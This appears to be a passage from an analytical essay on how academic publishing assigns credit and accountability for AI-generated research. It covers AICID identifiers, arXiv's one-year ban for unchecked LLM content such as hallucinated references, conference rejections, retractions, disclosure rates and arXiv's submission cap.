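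The first half of the argument succeeds against anyone who expects every author to understand the entire paper, but it does little to support AI authorship. Levy thinks AI models would also fail the third and least demanding standard, because they can't take responsibility even for their own part, now or in the foreseeable future. Only the first option would allow them as authors, because it drops the requirement to take responsibility.

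Incomplete responsibility is also different from none. If 40 people sign a medical paper and each can answer for one part, a reader may have to write to several of them and might find a gap that none can explain. If only Claude signs, the reader can't reach anyone through the byline, even when somebody at Anthropic could explain the whole argument.

### Separating credit from accountability

One way to resolve the dispute is to record what an AI system contributed without making it an author. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a 2026 ICML position paper, divides AI contributions into four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer) and matches each to a form of credit other than authorship. Under this proposal, even if an AI system made a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, a standard disclosure would describe its role and humans would remain accountable. Pennock made a similar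 suggestion in American Scientist, comparing AI tools to the Panavision cameras listed in a film's credits.

Under this scheme, the invariant subspace paper could describe Claude as an autonomous discoverer and list the researchers who confirmed the argument as accountable for it. Readers would learn more from this than from either company's current byline. But the researchers might also receive most of the credit, because hiring committees count authorships and may not read disclosures. Giving them a separate title, such as guarantor, would make it clearer that they had vouched for the idea but hadn't come up with it.

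Max Lieblich, a mathematician at the University of Washington, would go further and treat AI contributions like human ones. As Torres summarises the proposal, an AI system would be a co-author if it contributed something substantive and appear in the acknowledgements if it only assisted. Lieblich thinks that asking people to "disclose" AI use implies that they should be ashamed of it. Equal treatment would remove that implication and give accurate credit. But human co-authors also agree to answer for the paper. An AI co-author would receive credit without taking on that responsibility, so its human co-authors would have to take on its share.

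### An identifier for AI authors

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) leaves open whether AI systems should be authors and proposes a way to trace the person behind one. Many researchers have an ORCID, a permanent number that distinguishes them from others with the same name. AICID would give AI systems similar numbers. A public record would show the system's name, underlying model and version, and registration date.

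Most importantly, every AICID must link to at least one human's ORCID. That person must log in and authorise the registration, so an AI agent could not register itself. If a paper signed by the agent contained invented data, an editor could look up the agent's AICID and find the person responsible. Publishers could also store the AICID with the article, which would let databases label or filter AI-authored papers automatically.

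Vidal and Monperrus had already helped to show why this might be needed. In an earlier experiment called Project Rachel, an AI identity published more than a dozen papers and received citations and an invitation from a journal editor to review a manuscript. They also cite the opposite case, in which somebody published an AI-generated article under a real researcher's name without the researcher's knowledge.

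AICID would help most with operators who are willing to identify themselves. Someone who wants to pass off an AI agent as a person will not register it, so an editor can't treat a missing number as evidence of a human author. The link also proves less than a signature does, because the operator authorises the agent once and it might then produce hundreds of papers that the operator has never read. A stronger version would require the operator to approve each paper.

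A company would have to decide whose ORCID to use. For the 722 manuscripts, the ORCID might belong to a senior mathematician with the time and authority to organise corrections, or to a junior employee who happened to run the model. The junior employee could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the company's decisions. The record should name the company as well as the person, so that readers know who has the power and money to put things right.

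Another problem is deciding when an AI author has become a different one. AICID lets the operator choose whether a new model gets a new number or keeps the old one, so a company could give its latest model the reputation of an earlier one, or register again to leave behind a record full of errors. A careful reader could still connect the two numbers, because both would link to the same human.

### Venues that accept AI authors

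arXiv doesn't let AI systems submit papers directly. Two newer platforms were built for them. Researchers designed aiXiv as a place to publish AI-generated research, and AgentRxiv lets AI agents post preprints and build on each other's work. Vidal and Monperrus suggest that such platforms require an AICID with every submission.

A separate venue makes it obvious that an AI system produced the paper, and it spares the editors of ordinary journals from screening it. It also gives researchers somewhere to study what AI agents can do. But it can't keep the results separate for long, because people will cite any that are useful. If agents also cite each other's papers, an error can spread through many papers before a person reads the one where it began.

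A scientist who cites a result from one of these platforms still has to decide whether to trust it. They can check a short proof or look for a formal version, but for an experiment they need someone who can show that it took place. If the paper has only an AI author, the operator is the only person they can ask.

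## What happens to authors who did not check, and to their co-authors?

The consequences for authors who did not check a paper's AI-generated content depend largely on where they submitted it. A journal may ask for a corrected reference list, a conference may reject a paper it has already accepted, and arXiv may ban every listed author for a year.

### arXiv's one-year ban

Dietterich (2026), the chair of arXiv's computer science section, wrote on X on 14 May 2026 that under arXiv's rules each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper. If a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check what an LLM generated, he said, arXiv can't trust anything in it. The authors then lose access to arXiv for a year. After that, a reputable peer-reviewed venue has to accept their papers before arXiv will post them.

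Dietterich's examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and comments that an LLM had addressed to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary. One comment included the words "the data in this table is illustrative" and an instruction to fill in real numbers. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, counts such placeholder data as a third kind of evidence. This makes sense because a table of made-up results is much worse than a stray sentence.

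The thread also listed plagiarism, bias and other faults for which authors are responsible. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported these as grounds for the ban, but Dietterich limited the ban to cases where there was proof that the authors had not checked.

Software flags suspicious submissions, and readers can complain about papers that arXiv has already posted, according to CERN Courier (2026). A moderator must then document the problem, and the section chair must confirm it before arXiv imposes a penalty. Authors can appeal, as Peters (2026) reported in The Verge, but they get no warning for a first offence. arXiv's decisions on appeals against ordinary moderation are final and come without feedback. If arXiv handles bans the same way, an author may never learn why an appeal failed.

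In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that authors can ask for reinstatement after the one-year suspension. In a number of cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, arXiv will then ask for peer-reviewed work, and it typically lifts this restriction after three such submissions. Early reports made the penalty sound harsher, as Ars Technica (2026) described the peer-review condition as permanent and Dietterich had not mentioned an end to it.

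This condition is much harder on junior researchers. A professor who publishes ten papers a year might meet it in a few months, while a doctoral student who publishes one a year would need about three years. The condition is also a poor test of whether someone now checks references, since peer reviewers often miss invented ones.

Neither arXiv's moderation policy nor its code of conduct mentions the one-year ban, although arXiv has since added its new submission cap to the moderation policy. The code provides only for "a warning or suspension", and the policy lets arXiv accept only journal-published work from some authors. FlowingData suggested in May that arXiv put the rule on its own site. That would be fairer to authors, and it would help arXiv, which Dietterich told Nature was publicising the penalty as a deterrent. arXiv had punished breaches of its code before, but had only recently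 set a standard penalty for misusing generative AI.

### Why arXiv asks for proof

Authors may still use LLMs to write papers for arXiv. The Next Web (2026) explains that, because the standard is narrow, arXiv does not have to decide whether AI-assisted writing is acceptable or prove that a machine drafted a paper. Moderators only need to find something that anyone who checked the paper would have removed.

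Dietterich's main reason is that such a mistake casts doubt on the rest of the paper. If authors aren't checking simple things, he asked in Nature, "what else are they not checking for?" The inference is reasonable, but some mistakes support it more strongly than others. A leftover comment from an LLM shows that nobody read that passage properly before submitting it. A single invented reference could get past a real check, as it did for Maxim Topaz, or come from a false entry in Google Scholar. These innocent explanations become very unlikely if most of the reference list is invented.

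Sigurðsson described the threshold differently, as "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". An author who uses a chatbot, checks the references and misses a fabricated one would cross his threshold, because an LLM did invent the reference. The same author arguably wouldn't cross Dietterich's, which is the better threshold because it matches the reason for the ban.

Even if arXiv applies the rule perfectly, it will miss some serious offenders. An author who has an LLM invent plausible measurements and then proofreads the paper carefully leaves no such evidence. Universities and journals have to deal with that kind of fraud, as they did before LLMs.

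### Rejections, corrections and retractions

Conferences mostly punish authors by rejecting their papers. After accepting papers for its 2026 meeting, ACL scanned the final versions with software and had experts check every flagged reference. The chairs then desk-rejected more than 100 of the papers, removing them without another round of review. They considered a non-existent reference a breach of ACL's ethics policy whether a person or an LLM had made it up. They therefore did not have to prove that anyone had used AI, and authors could not use Google Scholar as an excuse.

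The organisers of NeurIPS faced a harder decision, because authors had already presented their papers when GPTZero reported invented references in at least 53 of them. Jessica (2026), in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, sets out the choice between retracting such papers and letting the authors correct them. Fortune (2026) reports that, by long-standing norms, even one fabricated citation would in principle be grounds for rejecting a paper. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* adds that NeurIPS and ICLR both consider hallucinated citations grounds for rejection or retraction. The chairs can still let an author fix one bad reference, since having grounds to reject or retract a paper does not oblige them to do so.

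Some penalties affect more than the offending paper. In its position-paper track, NeurIPS may reject everything an author has submitted if the author broke the promise not to let AI write the paper. ICML warns group leaders about "cascading desk rejections", which can affect all of their submissions and everyone who submits with them. A student's paper could therefore be rejected because the professor who co-authored it also co-authored another paper that broke the rules. This is harsher than arXiv's ban in one respect, since the student never signed the offending paper. ICML also collects the names of people who violate its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals that ask, according to ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*.

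ICLR also announced that for 2026 it would desk-reject papers whose authors had used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, so even a paper with no errors could be rejected. ICMJE treats nondisclosure as misconduct only in some circumstances, and also allows for "corrective action". An editor can therefore ask an author who forgot to mention an LLM to add a sentence, and reserve accusations of misconduct for authors who deliberately hid their use of one.

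Journals and book publishers can correct or retract what they have published. Tay describes a machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted after it could not verify 25 of the 46 references. According to the retraction notice, the publisher no longer had confidence in the book's reliability. Springer Nature also retracted the article in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?* (Grove, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the British Educational Research Association removed 19 papers containing suspected AI-generated references. The association decides case by case. Its publisher's software screens submissions for faulty references, and editors reject the article or ask for corrections, depending on how serious the errors are.

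David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University who works on research integrity, told Grove that hallucinated references merit retraction even when they are unintentional. He argues that retractions exist to correct the literature, and that readers can no longer trust such a paper even if its main conclusions are unaffected. His argument is convincing for the machine-learning book, where a reader couldn't tell which claims had any support. It is much less convincing for a paper with one invented reference among 60 good ones, if the authors can explain the error and the claim it was cited for has other support. Correcting the list and saying publicly what was wrong would then serve readers better than a retraction.

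Whether a paper is corrected or retracted matters more to authors than it used to. Grove reports that India's main research funder will soon require applicants to declare any retractions from the past five years and the reasons for them. Vietnam's science ministry recommends that institutions punish misconduct by reclaiming funds and barring people from future projects. Sholto David, who investigates manipulated images in papers, worries that such penalties could unfairly affect students. He also fears that universities will be less willing to retract bad work if retractions count against them in rankings, as they will in India.

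### One careless author out of five

Suppose five people write a paper about detecting cracks in bridges. A technician built the sensors, a doctoral student collected the data, a statistician analysed them, and a professor led the project. A postdoc wrote the introduction and pasted in three references invented by an LLM, without telling the others about the LLM. An arXiv moderator finds the invented references.

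Under arXiv's rule, all five lose access for a year. Two other ways of assigning responsibility would lead to different results:

| | Joint responsibility | Responsibility by contribution | A single guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the ban | All five | The postdoc | The professor, if the team chose the professor as guarantor |
| Fairness | Four people suffer for a colleague's act, although each could have looked up the references | The penalty falls on the person who made the mistake, but a professor who never asked about it escapes | The professor agreed to the job, but the postdoc may escape |
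| Deterrence | Everyone has a reason to check, and a reason to hope that somebody else has | The postdoc has a strong reason to check, the others hardly any | One person knows that the job is theirs |
| Ease of use | arXiv needs only the byline | Someone has to find out who did what | The team has to name the guarantor in advance |

The usual objection to joint responsibility, that co-authors can't check work outside their own field, is a good one for errors in the sensor readings but not for invented references. The technician may not be able to judge the statistics but can look up a title in a minute or two. If five people all check a list of 50 references, though, they will spend more than eight hours on a job that one of them could do in under two. A sensible team gives the job to one person, and the others make sure it gets done.

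Whether joint responsibility deters carelessness depends on how co-authors react to each other. If each of the five had an independent 30% chance of checking the references, the chance that at least one did so would be:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

But if each of five authors assumed that a colleague would check the references, and the chance of each author checking fell to 10%, the chance that anyone checked would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). One guarantor who checked the references on half of all papers would do better. These percentages are made up, but they show why threatening everyone may achieve less than giving one person the job.

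Joint responsibility also makes a ban more likely for people who collaborate widely. If 1% of papers contain an invented reference, about the share reported for NeurIPS in 2025, a statistician who co-authors 20 papers a year has an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of being on at least one such paper. Even after handling every number carefully, the statistician may be much more likely to be banned than a careless author who writes one paper alone.

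The best solution is to separate responsibility for the paper from liability to a ban. All five authors, including the technician, should have to help correct the paper. The postdoc should be banned, and so should the professor if nobody in the group had the job of checking. Under the APS guidelines, the professor would also be responsible for the postdoc's introduction.

The drawback of penalizing only the authors who did not check is that somebody has to establish who they were. arXiv does not settle authorship disputes within a team, and its volunteers are in no position to question co-authors who blame each other. A professor could also press a postdoc to take all the blame. Joint responsibility avoids such inquiries, which is probably its greatest practical advantage.

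Authors could make an inquiry unnecessary by stating in the paper who checked the references. arXiv could then ban that person and whoever supplied the invented references, if known, and warn the rest. Without such a statement, every author would remain liable. The US National Academy of Sciences likewise holds all authors responsible for a paper unless it says how responsibility is divided. The person named should also be required to have the power to stop the submission, because some teams would otherwise give the job to a student who couldn't delay it.

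### People listed without consent, and very large teams

arXiv already makes two exceptions to joint responsibility. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that it applies only if everyone listed has consented to the paper. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich had raised this problem in reply to Dietterich's thread, asking whether a stranger could get him banned by adding his name to an AI-generated paper. Under the exception, the stranger can't. arXiv regards adding someone without their knowledge as major misconduct and would generally refer it to the stranger's institution.

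Consent may be hard to establish afterwards, because a genuine co-author facing a ban has a reason to deny having agreed. Felipe Herrera, another reader of the thread, suggested that arXiv ask co-authors to confirm their authorship. arXiv could do this with little effort by sending an automatic message to each listed author before posting. If the message included the final text, careful co-authors would also have a last chance to read it. In the bridge example, the postdoc might have added the references the night before submission, after the other four had approved a draft without them, so that they had agreed to be authors but had not approved the submitted version.

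The other exception is for collaborations of thousands of people, such as those that run large physics experiments. arXiv would not suspend every member. It would expect the collaboration to identify the member who posted the paper without clearance and to impose the main penalty. arXiv would also watch that member's submissions closely and might suspend the member too. Sigurðsson said that this had happened several times, and that outsiders had also listed a collaboration as an author without telling it.

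This is sensible because a large collaboration usually has its own process for approving papers and can find out who bypassed it. But it assigns responsibility by contribution, which is hard to reconcile with a clause that makes each author individually responsible for everything. It also leaves out mid-sized teams. Vitomir Kovanovic, a professor at Adelaide University, argues in ScienceAlert (2026) that banning everyone seems harsh when one author out of dozens or hundreds included an invented reference. A hospital study with 60 authors is too large for everyone to supervise everyone else, but may have no committee for arXiv to defer to. arXiv could extend the exception to any team that can show it had a checking process and identify who ignored it.

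### Can arXiv enforce the ban?

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that he doubted it. The audit by Zhao and colleagues implies that authors post thousands of manuscripts with hallucinated references on arXiv every year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, he argued, authors will have little incentive to change.

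Submissions have grown since he said this. arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), relaying a report in Nature, says nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day. It also reports that arXiv banned a group of authors over hallucinated references in May, so arXiv has acted on its threat, though the outlet does not give the number banned.

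arXiv doesn't have to catch everyone for the ban to matter. If it banned only one in 50 of the authors who post invented references, the expected penalty would be about a week without arXiv, compared with less than two hours to check 50 references. Few people weigh risks so calmly, however, and someone who buys a single paper to get a promotion may not care about losing access next year.

Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed the ban because science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms". She thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. The psychologist Brian Nosek told Nature that he had informal evidence that a small number of people produce a substantial share of the low-quality AI papers. If he is right, banning a few people could remove many of those papers.

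People can also take their papers elsewhere. Natalie Khalil, who founded an AI peer-review service, made this point in Nature when arguing against the ban. Dietterich answered that the fact that irresponsible researchers can publish elsewhere does not justify letting them post on arXiv. He is right about what arXiv owes its own readers, but protecting the literature as a whole will require other platforms to check submissions too.

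Uneven enforcement is a more serious problem. Dietterich wrote on X that a standard LLM detection algorithm picks out papers for scrutiny, although The Next Web thought arXiv could apply the rule without an AI-detection system. He agreed that both the software and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study them. Minas Karamanis, commenting on a post by the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), expects non-native English speakers and researchers at less-connected institutions to suffer most, because detectors often flag formal prose and well-known professors get second chances. 4gravitons replied that arXiv would act only on mistakes too blatant to be accidental.

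That reply doesn't address bias in choosing which papers to examine. Suppose 1% of papers by native speakers and 1% of papers by non-native speakers contain invented references. The detector selects 10% of native speakers' papers and 20% of non-native speakers' papers, and is no better than chance at finding the bad ones. For every 10,000 papers from each group, moderators would find 10 offending papers by native speakers and 20 by non-native speakers. Non-native speakers would receive twice as many bans for the same conduct, even if every ban were justified.

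arXiv could avoid this by checking the references in every submission. Kovanovic proposes that AI systems look up each reference and that people then examine the suspicious ones. But false alarms would keep the moderators busy. If arXiv's software flagged papers at the same rate as the software Sakai and colleagues used, volunteers would have to examine about 165 papers a day, of which roughly 150 would be false alarms. That is a heavy load for volunteers, though arXiv could begin with papers that have several suspicious references, where false alarms are much rarer.

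According to 澎湃新闻, Dietterich said in October that arXiv was testing LLM-based moderation tools but was far from using them. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that such tools take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt.

4gravitons, who supports the ban, would rather make invented references impossible. Physicists can already copy citations from a database called INSPIRE. If arXiv required authors to link most references to a record of the cited work, an invented reference would produce an error message before submission. The rule would need exceptions for unpublished manuscripts and private communications, and authors could still cite a real paper that doesn't support their claim. Even so, the rule would prevent many of the errors that arXiv now punishes.

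### Honest mistakes and misconduct

Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compared an AI-generated false reference to driving slightly over the speed limit. He told Grove that it deserves a ticket but not "the death penalty". He argued that economics papers pick up errors as they pass between co-authors, and that some authors' time is worth thousands of dollars an hour. He also thinks that invented references do little damage because they are so obviously wrong, and that citing a real work for a claim it doesn't contain is much worse.

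Miller has a point about misused sources, which mislead readers more effectively than invented ones and seldom lead to a penalty. Kovanovic also notes that authors don't get banned for poor evidence or illogical arguments. But invented references are often hard to spot. Expert reviewers at NeurIPS missed them, and later authors have copied them from one another. An author whose time is too valuable to spend on checking can ask a colleague or pay an assistant to do it.

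Stephen Vainker, an independent researcher who has reported suspected hallucinations to education journals, told Grove that a one-year ban was lenient. He thinks an author who cites a nonexistent work is adding references without reading them. That is usually true, but a penalty without a prior warning should allow for exceptions, so arXiv could ask authors for an explanation before deciding. An author with one invented reference and notes on the other 59 papers could correct the list and receive a warning, while an author who had opened none of the cited papers would get the ban.

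*AI in research (2026)*, an article on the publisher Frontiers' website, calls in its subtitle for an end to "treating every AI-related issue as misconduct". A charge of misconduct can end a career. US federal rules define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest errors. Sanders similarly thinks that hallucinated references might amount to misconduct if they are repeated and show intent or recklessness.

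By this test, Topaz made an honest mistake. An author who knows that LLMs invent some references and pastes in ten without opening any of them is probably reckless. Someone who has never heard of the problem may only be negligent, although that is harder to believe each year. Placeholder data can be more or less serious than a false reference, depending on the author's intent. Forgetting to replace a table clearly labelled as illustrative is gross carelessness, but deleting the label and presenting the numbers as measurements is fabrication.

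arXiv doesn't have to decide between these descriptions to protect its readers. Dietterich's reason for the ban is that the paper can't be trusted, and moderators can reach that conclusion from the text without knowing what the author intended. They can't establish intent in the same way. A university can, because it can look at drafts, chat logs and raw data and interview everyone involved, so it should be the one to decide whether to call the error misconduct.

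## Has stating the rule changed what authors do?

Publishers hope that stating the rule will make authors more careful from the start, while bans and retractions deal with those who have already been careless. If it does, more authors should disclose their AI use, more should check what the AI produced, and editors should receive fewer careless papers. Disclosure is the easiest of these to measure, because a paper either contains a statement or doesn't. Checking leaves few traces, and the number of careless papers depends on much more than the rules.

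### Disclosure in journals

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70% had an AI policy. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure.

He and Bu then estimated the share of AI-generated text in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers. LLMs overuse certain adjectives, so the mix of adjectives in a large group of abstracts roughly indicates that share, though it can't show who wrote any particular abstract. The share grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Nearly all the policies allowed AI writing as long as authors disclosed it, so this growth doesn't mean that authors were breaking the rules.

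Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text the team could search, only 76 (0.1%) stated in the methods or acknowledgements that the authors had used AI to help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but by then the estimated share of AI content was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

The true gap is probably smaller. Some journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see, and a search of the methods and acknowledgements could miss a separate declaration. Some authors had only used AI to polish their English, which their journal may not have required them to mention. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may predate it. Together, these factors could make the gap considerably smaller than 40 to 1, but they are unlikely to eliminate it.

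Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures were in journals with an AI policy. About 70% of the journals had a policy, so this is roughly the share one would expect if policies made no difference. The comparison is crude because there were few disclosures and some journals publish more papers than others.

He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the rules or may worry about how editors and reviewers will react. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) emphasised the worry about reactions. Bradford reports in The Scientist that one critic, Glynn, blames publishers for exempting "light editing", which has no clear boundary. Clearer rules would help authors who are confused but not those who are afraid, because disclosing AI use risks suspicion and editors will seldom catch authors who don't disclose it.

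An author can sign a responsibility statement without admitting to anything, so signing doesn't carry the risk that disclosing AI use does. Low disclosure rates are therefore weak evidence about whether authors accept responsibility for their papers.

### Disclosure in mathematics

Mathematicians disclosed AI use far more often in 2026. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers every new paper in arXiv's classical analysis and representation theory categories from 14 to 18 September. Of the 152 papers, 85 (55.9%) had no statement about AI, and in six the authors said they had used none. The other 61 (40%) disclosed some use, 53 (34.9%) for the mathematics and eight only for things like language, typesetting or figures.

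Abrishami (2026), in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the share of all arXiv mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Quanta Magazine reported that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions by late November.

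| Count | Papers | Period | What counted as disclosure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 journal papers in many fields | Since 2023 | AI help with writing | 0.1% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | April 2026 | Any acknowledged AI use | 4% |
| Abrishami | Mathematics preprints on arXiv | August 2026 | Any acknowledged AI use | 25% |
| De Bie | 152 preprints in two areas of mathematics | 14–18 September 2026 | Any acknowledged AI use | 40% |
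| Quanta Magazine | New mathematics papers | By late November 2026 | AI contributions | About half |

Timing probably explains much of the difference. The rate for mathematics rose sixfold in four months of 2026, but He and Bu's last quarterly figure is from early 2025. Journal papers also appear months after their authors write them, so they reflect older habits than preprints do.

The counts also measure different things. He and Bu left out statements about using AI in the research itself, which make up most of De Bie's total. Eight of De Bie's papers, about 5%, reported only non-mathematical help. That is still well above 0.43%, but much closer to it than 40% is. De Bie also read the papers personally, while He and Bu used keywords and an LLM to find statements in tens of thousands of papers.

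Disclosure also varies by field. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge LLM use. Mathematicians may have a stronger reason to disclose it. The proof is usually the main achievement of a mathematics paper, so an author who hides that an AI model found it takes credit for the most important idea.

arXiv's policy can't explain the rise in 2026 by itself, because arXiv has required authors to report significant AI use since early 2023. Other things changed that year. AI models became much better at research mathematics, and in June the Leiden Declaration recommended that mathematicians disclose their use of AI. The Declaration may have persuaded some people, but the counts can't separate its influence from that of the models.

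The rise may not mean that authors have become more open. Suppose 10% of mathematics preprints involved AI in April and 62.5% did in August. If authors disclosed the AI use in 40% of those preprints in both months, the share of all preprints with a disclosure would rise from 4% to 25%, although nobody had become more willing to disclose. To measure openness, researchers need to know how many authors used AI without saying so. De Bie thinks the 34.9% probably underestimates how many papers used AI for the mathematics.

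De Bie also wrote individually to the papers' roughly 300 authors, asking them to add a statement or improve the one they had. By the time of writing, De Bie had received 33 replies, and several authors promised to add a statement when they next revised their paper. A polite email from a colleague in the field is harder to ignore than a clause on a website. Sending the emails took so much time, however, that De Bie stopped after one week instead of the planned two.

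SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms, required authors to disclose AI use. Kretschmer, who reviewed for the conference, calls the requirement vague and "effectively useless" in *On AI Disclosures* (2026). Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few of those who tried to comply gave enough detail to help reviewers. Kretschmer wants conferences to require more detailed disclosures. This would help reviewers judge papers by honest authors, but it wouldn't make other authors more honest.

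### Does accountability make people check?

One group of SODA authors admitted in their reply to reviewers that they had never read their own paper. LLMs had generated all of it, and the authors wanted to see whether it would get past the referees. Kretschmer says experts gave another paper good scores after reading the first few polished pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. These are only two of the 42 papers in one reviewer's batch. Still, a statement of responsibility on a form is unlikely to stop people who submit an unread paper as an experiment.

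Most authors are not like this, and a reminder might make some of them more careful. The audits of hallucinated references can't show whether it does. Invented references became more common after publishers restated the rule, but so did the use of LLMs, and there might have been even more invented references without the rule.

Psychologists have studied the question more directly in cockpits. People who work with an automated aid tend to trust it too much, which researchers call automation bias. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid didn't report it, as when an author overlooks an important study because an LLM left it out. They make errors of commission when they follow bad advice from the aid although other information contradicts it, as when an author accepts an invented reference.

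In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who were made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than students who were not accountable.

What people have to account for seems to affect what they do, which is discouraging for scientific publishing. A responsibility statement makes authors accountable for accuracy, but their employers often reward them for the number of papers they publish. An author who expects questions about their publication count but not about their references has little reason to spend an afternoon checking the references.

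Professionals may also respond less than students. Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported a similar experiment with airline pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already know they answer for the flight, much as experienced scientists know they answer for their papers, so telling either group again may add little.

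Both experiments suggest that a responsibility statement would work better if authors saw it before they started the paper and expected someone to ask about their work. Most authors see it on a submission form, after they have finished the paper, and many never hear from a reader. However, neither experiment involved an LLM, and writing a paper takes far longer than flying a simulated flight.

A more famous study, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), seemed to show that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top rather than at the bottom. Part of the evidence came from drivers reporting their mileage to a car insurance company. Some government agencies changed their forms as a result.

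In 2020 the original team and two other researchers published six attempts to replicate the finding, including one with 1,235 participants that closely copied an original experiment. Signing first made no difference in any of them. The next year the blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal PNAS retracted the paper.

A journal therefore has no good reason to expect more honesty if it moves its responsibility statement to the top of the submission form. The retraction doesn't imply that declarations are useless, because the finding was about where people sign. One of the original experiments included a group that signed nothing, but PNAS retracted that comparison with the rest of the paper. Testing whether signing itself helps would require reliable comparisons between people who sign and people who don't. The experiments also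 studied lying, such as understating one's mileage to pay less. Authors who don't check their references are usually careless, and a declaration could affect carelessness and lying differently.

### The number of papers

arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions. The September 2026 total was a record and generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. arXiv had announced its one-year ban four months earlier, so the ban did not stop the growth. It may have slowed it, but two totals taken two years apart can't show this.

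Total submissions are also a poor measure of carelessness, because they include good papers that AI helped people finish sooner. But arXiv reports getting many more papers of little value. Gault (2026) quotes arXiv's descriptions of "thin papers of narrow scope" and dense papers written by AI, and reports that some researchers split one study into several articles. Thomas Dietterich told Gault that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

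On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Moderators could already use their discretion to restrict people who submitted far more than anyone could plausibly write. Boboris explains that AI has made it unclear how many papers a person can reasonably produce, and calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors.

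arXiv needs proof that authors didn't check their paper before it can ban them, but it can apply the cap just by counting papers. Because the cap doesn't depend on detecting AI text, it avoids the bias against non-native English speakers that detection software can introduce. However, it also delays careful authors who have three papers ready, and it still lets anyone submit two careless papers a month.

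The limit of two papers a month applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. According to the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026), large collaborations will probably get round it by having different members submit. A group of six could post 12 papers a month this way. That may be unfair to productive authors who work alone, but the limit puts the most pressure on solo authors and small teams, where hallucinated references are most common.

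The cap could improve quality without mentioning responsibility, because an author with five thin papers now has to choose the best two or combine them. But choosing the best two doesn't require checking their references, so the cap may reduce the number of careless papers without making authors more careful.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education. That is 4.4% more than in September, which also had 22 weekdays. Without the cap, the increase might have been larger. But even if 1,000 people had been submitting five papers a month, limiting them to two would remove only 3,000 papers, or about 7% of September's total. Moderators could still save more than 7% of their time if those papers were the hardest to moderate.

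arXiv has taken several other steps against AI-generated papers. Gault reports that in late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science, and that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one. SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further for a while. In November 2025 it stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months, which Cohen (2026), its director, says was meant to ease the pressure on moderators and give them time to write a policy. Like the cap, the pause spared moderators from having to judge whether each author had been careful, but it also turned away careful research because of its subject. With so many measures in force, nobody can attribute a change in submissions to any one of them, let alone to a sentence about responsibility that arXiv adopted in 2023.

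### Separating the statement from the penalty

A comparison of journals with and without a policy can't isolate the effect of a responsibility statement. Journals that adopt one may also check references more carefully, threaten authors with retraction or attract a different kind of author. He and Bu could only compare journals that had a policy of any kind with journals that had none, so their results don't show what difference the wording makes.

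A randomised experiment could. arXiv can't exempt some authors from responsibility or from the ban, but it can vary what it shows people when they start a submission. It could divide them at random into four groups:

| | No mention of a penalty | Reminder of the one-year ban |
|---|---|---|
| No responsibility statement | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Responsibility statement | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The difference between groups 1 and 3 is the effect of the statement alone, and the difference between groups 1 and 2 is the effect of mentioning the ban. Group 4 shows whether the statement adds anything once authors have the penalty in mind. If it doesn't, and group 3 also does no better than group 1, critics will have a good case that the statement is redundant, at least for changing authors' behaviour.

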